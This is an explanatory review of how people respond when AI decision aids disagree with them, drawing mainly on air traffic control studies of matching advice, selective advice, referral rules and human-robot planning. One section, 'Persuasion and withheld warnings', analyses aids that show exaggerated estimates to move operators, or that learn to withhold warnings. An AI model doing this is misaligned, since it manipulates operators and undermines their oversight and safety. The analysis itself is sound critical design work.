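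If two people already check every case, a tiebreaker can even save work. In the British study, the AI halved ordinary readings but raised arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading. From their counts, the saving seems closer to a third. The staff who do the extra arbitrations may also not be the ones who do fewer readings.

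Explanations don't require a second person, only more reading, but they seem to help less than one might hope. Berger and his co-authors compared their tree with 16 kinds of explained advice and found the tree more accurate in 11 of the comparisons. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because in three of the 11, participants saw the explanation but not the AI's answer, so they could hardly follow that answer. Among the other eight, the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero only for the dermatologists.

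The tree did worst against advice on hotel reviews that came with a statement of the AI's accuracy. That statement beat the tiebreaker by about six points, presumably because people who were nearly guessing learned from it that the AI was more accurate than they were. It would be less helpful where people and AI are about equally accurate, since it doesn't show which cases the AI got wrong.

In the car-pricing experiment, explanations improved decisions because people followed the advice more often, not because they got better at spotting its errors. This helps when the advice is usually better than the person's own judgement, but it increases overreliance when the advice is bad.

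Professionals often prefer to look for more evidence. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, cardiologists most often said they would order further tests if an AI contradicted their diagnosis. Many said they would ask a colleague or go back through the patient's records. A further test can reveal an error that the doctor and the AI share, but it costs money and delays treatment.

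Most of these remedies work only if the decision can wait. An air traffic controller with two aircraft converging, or a driver approaching a bend, has no time to consult a colleague or order a test. In such cases, designers have to deal with the disagreement beforehand, for example by matching the advice to the operator's way of working or withholding advice that is likely to mislead.

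## Does advice that matches the operator's own way of working prevent conflict?

Many traffic conflicts have several safe solutions. Westin, Hilburn and Borst (2015) designed one such conflict in *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*. Two aircraft, A and B, fly at the same altitude and speed towards a point where their paths cross at right angles, and both are equally far from it. Unless the controller acts, they will come closer than the required five nautical miles (about nine kilometres). The controller can keep them apart by turning either aircraft about 30 degrees left or right, changing their speeds, or turning both aircraft slightly.

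Suppose the controller wants to turn B right, so that it passes behind A, but an aid recommends turning A left, so that it passes behind B. Both solutions take account of all the relevant information, so more information won't settle the disagreement. An aid that also recommended turning B right would avoid it. *Strategic conformance* is the degree to which an aid's solution and reasoning match those of the individual operator. The controller sees only the solution, though, and an aid could reach the same one by a calculation that no controller would recognise.

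### Replaying controllers' own solutions

Earlier projects had tried to build aids that solve problems as people do. Eurocontrol, the European organisation for air traffic management, based a tool called CORA on solutions that groups of controllers preferred, but these might not match an individual controller's own solutions. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes how researchers on a project called MUFASA avoided this problem by recording controllers' own solutions and playing them back as automated advice, instead of using an algorithm.

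The participants were 16 volunteers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland: 12 en-route controllers, three trainees and a tower controller. In the first week they solved traffic conflicts by hand in 16 two-minute scenarios. These were four scenarios in four versions each, rotated and relabelled to disguise the repetition. In the fourth week the controllers met the same scenarios again, with an aid that gave advisories. Half of the advisories were the controller's own earlier solutions. The other half were a colleague's solutions to the same conflicts, and differed in the choice of aircraft, the type of instruction or the direction of the turn. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory, and said afterwards that they had not recognised any as their own.

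| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement, in standard deviations from the average | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

None of these differences is likely to be due to chance. But the amount of traffic affected acceptance almost as much as the match did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones, and Westin suspects that under time pressure they did not fully evaluate the advice. A high acceptance rate can therefore reflect time pressure as well as agreement. Sinaiko, whom Bainbridge quotes, had by contrast observed more overriding under heavy loads.

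The comparison may also exaggerate the value of matching advice. Westin acknowledges that the geometry of each traffic conflict favoured some solutions over others, and in such cases most controllers chose the same arrangement of the two aircraft. A contrasting solution from a colleague would then often have been unusual, and perhaps less convenient. Some of the 18-percentage-point gap may reflect the quality of the advice rather than its familiarity.

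### Why did controllers reject their own solutions?

Controllers rejected 64 of the 256 advisories based on their own solutions, or 25%. (Eight such advisories for each of 16 controllers would make only 128. The researchers used two rules for advisories that nobody answered, which either lapsed or took effect automatically, so each controller probably saw every advisory once under each rule. The rule made no difference, because controllers seldom let the time run out.)

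Westin, Borst and Hilburn looked for an explanation in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015). They mention that some of MUFASA's "own solutions" were averages of what a controller had done in the different versions of a scenario, not exact replays. A controller who rejected an averaged solution may never have chosen exactly that solution.

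The new study had 14 Swedish participants, of whom five were experienced controllers and nine were trainees. It examined whether controllers are inconsistent, whether they distrust automation as such, and whether a clearer display would help.

To measure consistency, the researchers had every participant solve the right-angle traffic conflict four times, hidden among other scenarios. Whether a participant was consistent depends on what counts as the same solution. A controller who turns aircraft A left one time and aircraft B right the next has changed both the aircraft and the direction, but the turned aircraft passes behind the other both times. Judged by whether the turned aircraft passed behind or in front, seven participants consistently sent it behind, four consistently sent it in front, and three did each twice. All five experienced controllers were consistent by this measure, though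 they did not all make the same choice.

The researchers looked for four such patterns and found that every participant followed at least one of them in at least three of the four attempts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who chose the aircraft and the direction by tossing coins would have about a 91% chance of turning the same aircraft, turning in the same direction or passing on the same side at least three times out of four. Ten of the 14 participants followed a pattern all four times, which is stronger evidence because the coin tosser would have only about a one-in-three chance of doing so.

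In a later analysis of all three of his experiments, Westin found that controllers were consistent in their broad choices, such as whether to pass in front or behind and whether to move one aircraft or both. They were inconsistent about details, such as whether to turn left or right and the exact heading. An advisory has to specify those details, so controllers can reject a replay of their own solution and then solve the traffic conflict in the same general way. This may well explain many of the 64 rejections.

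Westin and colleagues also found that eight of the 14 participants first intervened within the same 15-second window every time, but the timing of the other six varied by 22 to 35 seconds. An advisory based on a controller's average timing would sometimes arrive after that controller had already decided what to do.

The evidence on distrust of automation is very thin. The researchers told the five experienced controllers that some advisories came from another controller and others from automation. The five accepted 19 of 20 advisories, so the supposed source and the match could hardly have affected acceptance. Some said they had accepted advisories they disagreed with. They rated the "human" advisories as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same for both sources.

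The nine trainees compared two displays that marked the headings that would bring an aircraft too close to another. One marked them only for the aircraft's current speed, and the other for every possible speed at once. The trainees found the fuller display easier to understand, but accepted the same number of advisories with each. They accepted 14 of 18 advisories that matched their own solutions and 12 of 18 that did not. Westin and colleagues describe this as a replication of the MUFASA result, but a difference of two advisories could easily be due to chance.

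### Learning how each controller works

To give personal advice on new traffic conflicts, an aid would have to learn the controller's habits, because replaying old solutions would not help. *Building Strategic Conformal Automation for Air Traffic Control Using Machine Learning* (2018) showed that software could learn control strategies from demonstrations and use them in similar but new conflicts. It left open whether this would increase acceptance. Westin and colleagues describe a later experiment in which van Rooijen and others trained a separate model for each of 12 novices. These personal models predicted a novice's solutions better than a model trained on everyone's, and they worked best for the most consistent novices.

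The MAHALO project then tested personal advice on professional controllers in Italy and Sweden. In the first session each controller solved 36 traffic conflicts by hand, six scenarios six times each. Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised an aid that handled routine tasks and gave advisories of three kinds:

- Personal advisories followed the individual controller's earlier solutions.
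- Group advisories followed the solutions of the controllers as a group.
- Optimised advisories ignored the controllers' preferences and aimed to keep the aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes.

The researchers combined each kind with three levels of explanation. At the lowest level, controllers saw only a line showing the new heading. At the middle level, they also saw a diagram of the unsafe headings and speeds. At the highest level, a text explained the solution and gave the distance at which the aircraft would pass each other. Each controller saw all nine combinations twice, once in a traffic conflict with a 68-degree crossing angle and once in a conflict with a 134-degree angle.

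The researchers had planned to generate the personal advisories with a neural network trained for each controller, which would take an image of the display and output one of 16 ranges of heading change. With only 36 solutions per controller, about two per range, the networks performed too poorly to use. The researchers instead built the personal models by hand, looking for regular patterns in each controller's six solutions to a given traffic conflict. A few controllers were highly consistent, but most varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction, and how far apart they kept the two.

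Accounts of the project differ on the number of participants. Westin and colleagues recruited 34 controllers and analysed 32, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden, because the data from two were faulty. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, and the project page of Linköping University both give 36. The training data suggest why. The Swedish group model drew on 1,296 solutions from both countries, which is exactly 36 solutions from each of 36 controllers. Probably 36 people completed the first session and 34 came back for the second. (The abstract by Cocchioni and colleagues gives 35, which this doesn't explain.)

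### What the MAHALO trials found

Personal advice did not win consistently. After each advisory the controllers rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100:

| Site and crossing angle | Most agreement | Least agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | Optimised | Personal and group |
| Italy, 134 degrees | Depended on the explanation | Depended on the explanation |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | Personal and optimised | Group |
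| Sweden, 134 degrees | Personal and group | Optimised |

The other measures were also mixed. In the Swedish 68-degree case, controllers generally accepted personal advisories unchanged but often adjusted optimised ones by a few degrees. In the Italian 68-degree case, the pattern was reversed, and controllers rated the optimised advisories as closer to their own solutions than the personal ones were. This suggests that the personal models did not reflect each controller's own way of working very well, which is unsurprising given how little data they were based on.

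The optimised advisories also differed between the countries. In Italy, they came early and proposed small turns, with a target separation of 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles, depending on the crossing angle. In Sweden, they came later and had a target separation of more than ten nautical miles, about twice the required minimum. Swedish controllers who disliked this advice may simply have found it wasteful.

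Westin and colleagues go further than the results support when they conclude that personalisation helps make an advisory system more acceptable. The project's official summary, CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, says more cautiously that the match affected controllers' responses, "but not in a uniform direction". Cocchioni and colleagues also overgeneralise when they say that advice modelled on the group brings no added benefit, because controllers in the Swedish 134-degree case clearly preferred it to optimised advice.

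### How far apart should the aircraft pass?

The controllers' preferred separation distance did seem to matter. The researchers divided the controllers at each site into two halves by how close their usual separation in the first session was to the distance the optimised advisory aimed for. The closer half generally responded better to the optimised advice. In the Italian 134-degree case with full explanation, the median controller in this half left the proposed separation unchanged, while the median controller in the other half changed it by 2.57 nautical miles. In the same case in Sweden, the closer half reduced the separation by a median of 1.05 miles and the other half by 3.24 miles.

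The researchers made this division only after seeing the data. Seven measures, four combinations of site and angle, and three levels of explanation gave 84 possible comparisons, so about four would probably have looked significant by chance. The paper lists 11 significant results, and ten of them favour the half with the closer preference. The pattern is therefore probably real, though the tests are not independent.

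Thirty-six solutions are too few to train a neural network on a controller's whole way of working, but they give designers a reasonable estimate of how much space that controller likes to leave between aircraft. Westin and colleagues suggest that controllers might set this distance themselves, in an aid that otherwise optimises its solutions.

### Explanations can reveal a disagreement

The researchers had expected more explanation to make controllers more positive about the advice. It had no significant effect overall, and any trend was toward less positive views. Westin and colleagues think this is because the explanations made the intended separation easier to see. A controller who likes to leave seven miles might accept a line on the screen, but would object to text showing that the aid is aiming for ten.

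An explanation can thus start a conflict that the operator would otherwise not have noticed. That isn't necessarily a fault, because a good explanation should lead operators to reject poor advice more often, as the project's summary points out. A simple acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of how well an explanation works.

Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that operators don't need an explanation as long as the system is "doing the right thing". In these trials, the right thing was largely what the controller would have done anyway. An operator can't tell whether a solution is good from its familiarity, and would have no particular reason to check. Controllers in the project apparently saw this danger, since CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that they were open to using the system but less keen on accepting every solution without inspecting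 it first.

### Does an aid that copies its operator copy the operator's errors?

The main objection to matching advice is that an aid that imitates people will repeat their mistakes. Suppose a controller and an aid each get 10 of 100 cases wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about one case, and only one will be wrong in 18. In those 18 cases, their disagreement signals that somebody should look again. If the aid copies the controller perfectly, both will be wrong in the same ten cases, with no disagreement to signal the errors.

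Westin and his co-authors concede in the 2015 paper that a matching aid will sometimes reproduce human errors. Westin's thesis also raises the ethical concern that matching can increase trust in an aid regardless of how well it performs. His experiments could not measure the harm this might do, because in MUFASA and the 2015 study the researchers told participants that every advisory would solve the traffic conflict. The results therefore show how readily controllers follow safe advice. Nobody has tested whether controllers would catch a dangerous advisory less often if it looked like their own work. In MUFASA, controllers responded fastest, in 4.5 seconds on average, when they were shown their own solutions in busy traffic. They may have found familiar advice easier to evaluate, or they may have evaluated it less.

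An aid that imitates its operator also misses solutions the operator would not think of. For example, a controller who always turns one aircraft may never consider a small change of speed. Cocchioni and colleagues accept that personalised advice may make the whole system less efficient, and recommend checking its performance against set targets. Their guidelines say the aid should aim mainly to find the best solution, not to imitate the controller. It should adjust that solution to the controller's preferences where feasible, and explain any advice that goes against them.

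### Matching at first, or matching only in style

Supporters of strategic conformance have two replies to this objection. The first is that an aid could match the operator closely when it is new and less closely later. Controllers may not use an aid they don't trust, but they may need to use it before they can trust it. Westin and colleagues suggest that familiar advice could break this deadlock. Once controllers were used to the aid, it could gradually introduce different and better solutions, almost as a trainer would.

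This is plausible, but all the experiments were far too short to test it. Any trust built this way would also have a weak basis, because controllers whose aid has always agreed with them have learned little about how good its advice is when it disagrees. They would have a better basis for trust if the aid had sometimes disagreed with them from the beginning and they had been able to find out which was right.

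The other reply is that an aid can match the operator's style without copying the operator's judgement about safety. In the right-angle traffic conflict, it makes little difference which aircraft turns, so the aid could turn the one the controller would choose. It would still reject any solution that brought the aircraft within five miles of each other, even if the controller had often accepted such solutions. The aid would copy habits only where the safe options are about equally good.

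However, somebody has to decide how much of an operator's preference is a matter of taste, and this isn't always clear. Leaving 12 miles between aircraft is safer than leaving six, but it lengthens flights and takes up airspace that other aircraft may need. An operator's style can also affect other people. Controllers hand over their traffic to colleagues, who will find it harder to understand what is happening and why if everyone's aid works differently. Westin thinks some workplaces, such as the flight deck, may be better off with less individual variation.

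Advice can also influence how operators work. MAHALO's aid always turned just one aircraft, which did not suit controllers who prefer to turn both slightly. According to the project's summary, such advice may push people towards one kind of solution, and comparing it with their own plan takes extra work.

### Showing the options instead of choosing one

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) notes that controllers expect tidy headings, standard traffic flows and natural-looking manoeuvres, and that these stylistic preferences are extremely difficult to express in the formula that an optimiser minimises. Optimised routes can satisfy every formal requirement and still look erratic, which reduces trust and makes the manoeuvres harder to give to pilots in standard radio phrases. Controllers share most of these preferences, so an aid could learn them from many people's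 solutions. This would avoid the shortage of data that caused MAHALO's personal models to fail.

*Solution space path planning* (2026) still describes the trade-off between optimal performance and user acceptance as a central challenge. It also describes how to avoid part of the problem by showing controllers where the safe options are and letting them choose. The Maastricht control centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over part of north-western Europe, introduced a display based on this idea in 2024. Another display marks the areas where a controller can place a new waypoint without causing a traffic conflict or too much delay. Such displays suit both a controller who turns A and one who turns B, without anyone having to model either of them. However, the controller still has to do the work of choosing, which an advisory would have saved.

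## Can an aid predict when its user will disagree, and adapt its advice?

An aid can adapt to its operator without imitating the operator's solutions. For each decision, it can estimate whether its advice is likely to help that operator, and withhold the advice if it isn't. The estimate should account for the chance that the operator will follow the advice, because ignored advice can't help.

### How advice enters a quick decision

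Psychologists often explain quick choices between two answers with *evidence-accumulation models*. Evidence for each answer builds up separately, and the person gives whichever answer reaches its threshold first. A higher threshold makes answers slower but more accurate. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* adds that people who already favour one answer may start closer to that answer's threshold.

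In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues applied such a model to air traffic conflicts. Participants watched two aircraft fly towards a crossing point and had eight seconds to judge whether they would come too close. In the model, advice can make evidence build up faster for the answer it recommends (*excitation*) or more slowly for the other answer (*inhibition*).

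An example with invented numbers shows how inhibition works. Suppose a person gives an answer once the evidence for it reaches 10 units. Two aircraft are going to come too close, and the evidence for "too close" grows by 5 units a second while the evidence for "safe" grows by 3. Without advice, the person correctly answers "too close" after 2 seconds. If an aid wrongly advises "safe", and this slows the evidence for "too close" by 1 unit a second, the person still answers correctly, but after 2.5 seconds. If the advice slows it by 3 units a second, the person wrongly answers "safe" after about 3.3 seconds.

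Correct advice slows only the build-up of evidence for the wrong answer, "safe", so the operator reaches the right answer no sooner. The advice still helps because the rates at which evidence builds up vary from one decision to the next, and without it the operator would sometimes have chosen "safe".

Inhibition can't produce an answer by itself, because the recommended answer still needs evidence from the screen. Strong excitation could produce one, so the person might answer without really looking at the aircraft.

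The 24 participants were students and community volunteers. Each made 2,400 decisions over two days, half alone and half with advice that was right 90% of the time. The researchers warned them that wrongly accepting advice would carry a larger penalty than wrongly rejecting it.

| | With advice | Similar decisions without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 94% | 89% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 73% | 89% |
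| Time for a correct answer when the advice was right | 2.08 seconds | 2.03 seconds |
| Time for a correct answer when the advice was wrong | 2.48 seconds | 2.02 seconds |

Inhibition would produce this pattern. The fitted model closely reproduced accuracy and response times, and its estimates of inhibition were much larger than those of excitation.

With advice, participants were right in about 92% of cases (0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 73%), slightly more than the aid's 90% or their own 89% without it. That is better than the average result in the review of 106 experiments mentioned earlier, but the two kinds of aircraft pair were fairly easy to tell apart, since the aircraft passed either within 1.5 nautical miles of each other or at least 8.5 miles apart. Participants also learned of every error immediately, which operators rarely do.

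The model reproduced the decisions that Strickland and colleagues used to estimate it, which is easier than predicting the next decision. It also treats all pairs of aircraft that will come too close as alike, so it can't predict which pair will mislead an operator. Its rates depend on whether the aircraft really will come too close, which an aid in use would itself have to predict.

The model is more promising for predicting differences between people. Participants who gained most from correct advice also tended to lose most from incorrect advice, with a correlation of 0.79. This suggests that people differ considerably in how much weight they give to advice, right or wrong, and an aid could estimate this weight from an operator's record.

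How much weight users give the advice also depends on how reliable the aid is. *Automated decision aids* (2023) reports a similar experiment with aids that were right 75% or 95% of the time. Participants mostly treated the less reliable aid as an adviser, and it had smaller effects on their choices and response times. With the more reliable aid, they accumulated evidence directly from the advice, and the participants who did this more also trusted the aid more.

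Withholding doubtful advice makes an aid's remaining advice more reliable, so operators may begin to accept it while paying less attention to the screen. A prediction based on how operators used one version of an aid may therefore fail for a better version.

### When does advice help?

Advice can correct an operator's error or introduce a new one. If all errors are equally serious and interruptions cost nothing, an aid should give advice when

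P(operator wrong, aid right, advice followed) > P(operator right, aid wrong, advice followed)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aid has records of 100 past decisions in each of three traffic situations:

| Situation | Operator wrong, aid right | Of these, advice followed | Operator right, aid wrong | Of these, advice followed | Net gain from advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 | +5 |
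| Climbing | 5 | 2 | 10 | 4 | −2 |
| Overtaking | 10 | 2 | 6 | 3 | −1 |

The aid should give advice about crossing aircraft and withhold it about climbing aircraft, which the operator judges better than the aid does. The aid is right in most disagreements about overtaking aircraft, but its advice does harm because the operator rejects most of the good advice and accepts half of the bad. Comparing only the accuracy of the operator and the aid would not reveal this harm. Withholding the advice prevents the harm, but explaining it better might make it useful.

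An aid has to predict separately how often operators will accept right advice and wrong advice. If the two rates were equal, acceptance would affect only how much contradicting the operator helped or hurt, not whether it helped. Berger and colleagues found average acceptance rates of 34% for correct contrary advice and 20% for incorrect contrary advice. At those rates, contradicting the operator would help if the aid was right in more than 37% of disagreements.

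The decision can change if some errors are more serious than others. If the two errors corrected in the overtaking row were overlooked traffic conflicts and the three new ones were needless turns, the advice would be worth giving. When there is little time, advice with a small expected gain may not be worth the delay. In Strickland and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice delayed correct answers by almost half a second.

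### Learning when to advise

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) trained a program to decide when to show people an algorithm's advice. Participants estimated how likely defendants were to break the terms of their pretrial release. The program, trained on 6,250 estimates by 250 earlier participants, compared each new estimate with the algorithm's and showed the algorithm's only if it was likely to be more accurate.

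In the main experiment, 1,096 people recruited online judged 50 defendants each. The score is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better:

| When participants saw the advice | Score | Advice followed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| In about a third of cases, chosen at random | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| Always | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| When the program predicted that it would help | 0.781 | 73.5% |
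| Whenever the algorithm was in fact more accurate | 0.825 | 72.3% |

Selective advice was better than constant advice, though the algorithm alone still scored about 0.80. The last row is an upper limit, because it required knowing what each defendant went on to do.

Participants followed advice far more often when they did not always receive it, even when the cases with advice were chosen at random. Within the random group, those who happened to receive less advice were also more likely to follow it. Noti and Chen call this the *scarcity effect* and suspect that people get used to constant advice. Predictions of how often users will accept advice will therefore change once an aid starts to withhold it.

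Selective advice also preserved some of the participants' own strengths. People without advice estimated the risk as zero in 10.5% of cases, and these estimates were better than their average estimate. The algorithm never estimated zero, and people who always saw its advice almost never did. People who received selective advice still estimated zero in 11.0% of cases.

Noti and Chen's program predicts who will be more accurate, but not whether the person will follow the advice. In the example above, it would give the harmful advice about overtaking aircraft.

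### How do people react when an aid withholds advice?

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how people react when an AI *abstains*, meaning that it withholds advice in some cases. They analysed data from 455 participants, who made eight financial decisions, answering first and then seeing the AI's response. One group saw "No advice available" on two of the decisions, while the other received advice on all eight. The researchers compared how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

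| | Constant advice | Some advice withheld |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own expertise highly | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

Abstention made people who rated themselves as experts more willing to accept advice, relative to everyone else. Willingness fell slightly among the others, but that could easily be due to chance. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they reacted to abstention.

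The gain among self-rated experts seems to come mostly from preventing a decline. When their first answer was wrong, acceptance under constant advice fell from 57% early in the experiment to 41% later, while under abstention it rose from 61% to 67%. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgement, but in their analysis, reduced effort explains only about 2 points of the 15-point gap in acceptance between the groups. They found no sign that abstention increased the experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations, which counts somewhat against the idea that people value scarce advice more.

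The comparison may also exaggerate the benefit of withholding advice. When one group received no advice, the other was advised to choose a good option that the participant had not chosen, even if the participant's own choice was equally good. Some of the advice therefore contradicted participants needlessly. The researchers found no evidence that these contradictions caused the decline, but only 115 participants counted as experts.

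Participants had read that the AI would give advice when it was likely to help, but the AI withheld advice at random. All its advice was correct, and participants never learned whether they were right. The experiment therefore shows how people react to missing advice, but not whether they would notice an aid withholding advice that would have helped them.

### Giving advice after poor decisions

An aid can also wait to offer support until an operator seems to be making mistakes. IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, tested this in an air traffic control simulator with 18 students and staff, none of them professional controllers.

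The system counted a decision as poor if it created more new traffic conflicts than the best of four standard solutions (turning either aircraft left or right). After one, two or three poor decisions, depending on the condition, it gave advisories for 30 seconds.

The advisories reduced the number of new traffic conflicts participants created. Participants created about eight per run when advisories started after a single poor decision, and more when they started later or not at all. They accepted about 85% of the advisories, but their workload ratings did not improve, and they tended to report more frustration when advisories came more readily.

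Many participants complained that the advisories interfered with their plans. Participants sometimes deliberately put aircraft on conflicting courses to solve an urgent problem, intending to turn one again later. The system treated each instruction as final, so it classed part of a plan as an error. In terms of the rule above, it overestimated the chance that the operator was wrong. IJtsma and colleagues expect this problem to be worse with professional controllers, who plan further ahead. To avoid it, an aid would have to infer the operator's next steps as well as judge the current one.

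### Which decisions should go to a person?

Some systems make most decisions themselves and refer the rest to an operator. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, take into account that operators make more errors when they have more to do. For each task, they calculate a *referral index*:

*R*(*p*, *w*) = expected cost if the automation decides − expected cost if the operator decides

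Here *p* is the automation's estimate of the probability that an object on a radar screen is hostile, and *w* is the number of tasks it refers to the operator. In one of their examples, the penalty is 8 for a false alarm, 12 for a missed hostile object and 0.5 for each referral. Suppose the operator misjudges 10% of objects when the load is light and 30% when it is heavy (these error rates are invented).

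If *p* is 50%, the automation's best choice is to call the object hostile, with an expected loss of 0.5 × 8 = 4. The operator's expected loss is 1.5 under a light load, which gives an index of 2.5. Under a heavy load, the operator's expected loss rises to 3.5 and the index falls to 0.5. If *p* is only 5%, the expected loss is 0.6 if the automation calls the object harmless and 1.32 if a lightly loaded operator decides. The index is negative, so the automation should decide.

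For any given number of referrals, it is best to refer the tasks with the highest indices. The system calculates the total penalty for each possible number of referrals and picks the number with the lowest total. In an experiment with a simulated radar screen, this method worked significantly better than choosing referrals without using data on individual tasks.

The method assumes that, among objects of the same true type, the automation's errors are independent of the operator's. Evidence on tiebreakers suggests that objects that confuse the automation often confuse people too. If so, the index will overstate the value of referring them.

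### Why a large disagreement may not need review

Whether to send a case to a person should depend on who would be right, not on how likely that person is to disagree with the AI. Suppose the operator would disagree in 30 of 100 cases and be right in 10 of those 30. Letting the operator decide would correct 10 errors and introduce 20. In another group of 100 cases, the operator would disagree in only 8 but be right in 7 of them, so letting the operator decide would correct 7 errors and introduce one.

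Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, give another reason, which applies even if the human judgement is always right. A large disagreement can be predictable, and then nobody needs to ask the person. In an invented example, reviewers would rate the soundness of five papers 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and an AI rates them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Each AI score is two points too high, so subtracting two gives the reviewers' scores.

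A second AI gives every paper a 5. Its scores are only 1.2 points off on average, but they can't be used to tell which papers are better. Asking the reviewers adds much more information than it does with the first AI, even though the typical disagreement is smaller.

For a single aspect of a paper, Tan and colleagues' formula multiplies the variation in human scores that the AI's scores cannot predict by how strongly this variation affects the final judgement. If reviewers disagree unpredictably with the AI about an aspect that hardly affects that judgement, asking them about it would waste time.

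The formula was tested on papers submitted to a machine learning conference, which were scored on ten aspects such as originality and clarity. Human scores on the three aspects that the formula selected, together with the AI's scores, predicted the overall rating almost as well as human scores on all ten. Selecting the aspects with the largest disagreement worked substantially worse. However, a language model extracted the human scores from existing reviews, and no one reviewed papers this way, so the results would probably be worse in practice.

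### Persuasion and withheld warnings

Designers may be tempted to optimize an aid for how often operators accept its advice, because acceptance is easy to count. The aid could then score well by recommending what the operator was already going to do, or by presenting doubtful advice more persuasively.

Even training an aid to improve the final decision can lead to misleading advice. Suppose an operator puts a risk at 40%, the algorithm estimates 60%, and the operator usually moves halfway towards the advice. Showing 60% would move the operator to 50%, while showing 80% would move them to 60%. The exaggerated figure brings the operator to the algorithm's real estimate, but it is false, and operators who discover this will have good reason to discount later advice.

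Noti and Chen avoid this by training the algorithm only to make accurate estimates. A separate program decides whether to show each estimate but cannot change it. An aid can still influence people by showing only some of its accurate estimates.

In one study, constant advice led participants to rate 42% of the defendants who broke their terms as low risk, if estimates above 30% count as high risk. With selective advice, the figure was 51%. The share of other defendants wrongly rated as high risk fell from 38% to 23%. About a third of the defendants broke their terms, so selective advice would produce roughly 100 fewer false alarms and 30 more missed violations per 1,000 defendants. Constant advice would be preferable if a missed violation were more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

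The program's training may explain this shift. About two thirds of defendants kept to their terms, and for each of them the lower of two risk estimates was more accurate. The program could therefore do well by mostly showing advice that would lower a participant's estimate and withholding advice that would raise it. A similar program in air traffic control could learn to withhold warnings, because most pairs of aircraft are safe.

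A low chance of acceptance is also a poor reason to withhold a warning. Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 disagreements, and the operator follows 10% of its correct advice and 5% of its incorrect advice. On average, the advice corrects 9 errors and introduces 0.5, even though the operator rejects more than 90% of it. An aid designed for a high acceptance rate would withhold this advice. It would also collect no evidence that the operator had become more willing to accept its advice, unless it sometimes gave advice it predicted the operator would reject.

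Operators may also assume that nothing is wrong when an aid gives no advice. IJtsma and colleagues' system reduced this danger by warning controllers 130 seconds before two aircraft would come too close, even when it was not giving advisories. Other adaptive aids could similarly use predictions to decide when to offer suggestions, but give urgent warnings regardless of the predictions.

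## How can a machine plan around what its human partner is likely to do?

An aid that decides whether to show one piece of advice has to predict only one response, but a robot that carries a table with a human partner has to choose a series of movements, each of which may change what the partner does next. To plan them, the robot needs a *human model*, a formal description that it uses to predict what its partner will believe, choose or do.

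Most planners of this kind follow the same scheme. The human model gives the probability of each human action in each situation. For every action open to it, the machine multiplies the value of each possible joint result by its probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total. The machine can't observe traits such as stubbornness, so it assigns each one a probability, and revises it whenever the person does something. The value of an action *a* in situation *s* is

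*V*(*a*) = Σ *b*(*θ*) × *P*(*h* | *s*, *a*, *θ*) × *U*(*s*, *a*, *h*)

The sum runs over every trait *θ* the person may have and every response *h* they may give. *b*(*θ*) is the machine's current probability for the trait, *P* is the probability that a person with that trait gives that response, and *U* is the value of the joint result.

### Insist or yield?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot prefers plan A and its operator prefers plan B. Plan A is worth 10 if the operator follows it, and plan B is worth 3 if the robot yields. If neither yields, the result is worth 0. The robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to the operator being stubborn and 0.5 to the operator being adaptable. A stubborn operator follows plan A with probability 0.1, and an adaptable one with probability 0.7.

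At the start, the chance that the operator will follow plan A is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.4. Insisting is worth 4 and yielding is worth 3, so the robot insists.

The operator refuses. A stubborn operator does this with probability 0.9 and an adaptable one with probability 0.3, so the probability that this operator is stubborn rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

The chance that the operator will follow plan A falls to 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.25. Insisting is now worth only 2.5, so the robot should yield. With these values, it should insist only if the probability that the operator is stubborn is below two thirds.

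This calculation treats each attempt as the last, which a planner that looks further ahead would not do. If the robot can still switch to plan B after a refusal, insisting once is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8 at the start, not 4. By the same reasoning, a second attempt, followed by yielding if it fails, is worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 3 = 4.75, which is more than the 3 for yielding at once. Without a penalty for clashes, trying once more is always better than yielding while time remains. Looking ahead makes a machine more persistent, so its designers have to assign a penalty to conflict. In this example, a second attempt stops being worthwhile once the penalty for a clash exceeds about 2.3.

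### A robot that tries to change its user's mind

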